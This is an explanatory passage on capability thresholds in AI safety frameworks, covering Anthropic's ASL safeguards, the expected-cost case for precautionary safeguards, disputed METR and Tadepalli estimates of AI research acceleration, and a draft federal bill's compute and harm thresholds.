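Many AI companies use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To test for this ability, a developer might have novices attempt a simulated version of the work, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success.

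Anthropic's framework links capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security and deployment safeguards. A capability threshold still works as algorithms improve, because it applies even to a model that reaches the dangerous capability with a tenth of the compute. It also doesn't restrict large but harmless models. However, it is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

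When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a company can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025, applying ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion from a model that had crossed the threshold, they are worth applying whenever the chance that it has crossed is above 1%. The calculation is harder when the safeguard is to stop development, because the company could lose its place among the leaders over a false alarm.

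The judgment also gets harder as models improve. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3, but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to be reliable for Opus 5. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions.

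Different models of the same evidence can give quite different answers. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli got less than 50% after allowing for the extra computing power the company would have bought to make use of faster researchers. A 60% threshold, for example, would trigger safeguards under METR's analysis but not under Tadepalli's.

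A law can use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and capability to decide what happens after the tests. Anthropic's draft federal bill roughly follows this approach. It treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This harm limit is set in fixed units, like a ceiling on effects, but someone has to predict the harm before it happens. A compute threshold that is too low makes some developers run unnecessary tests, while one that is too high may let a dangerous model reach the public without anyone being required to predict its harm.
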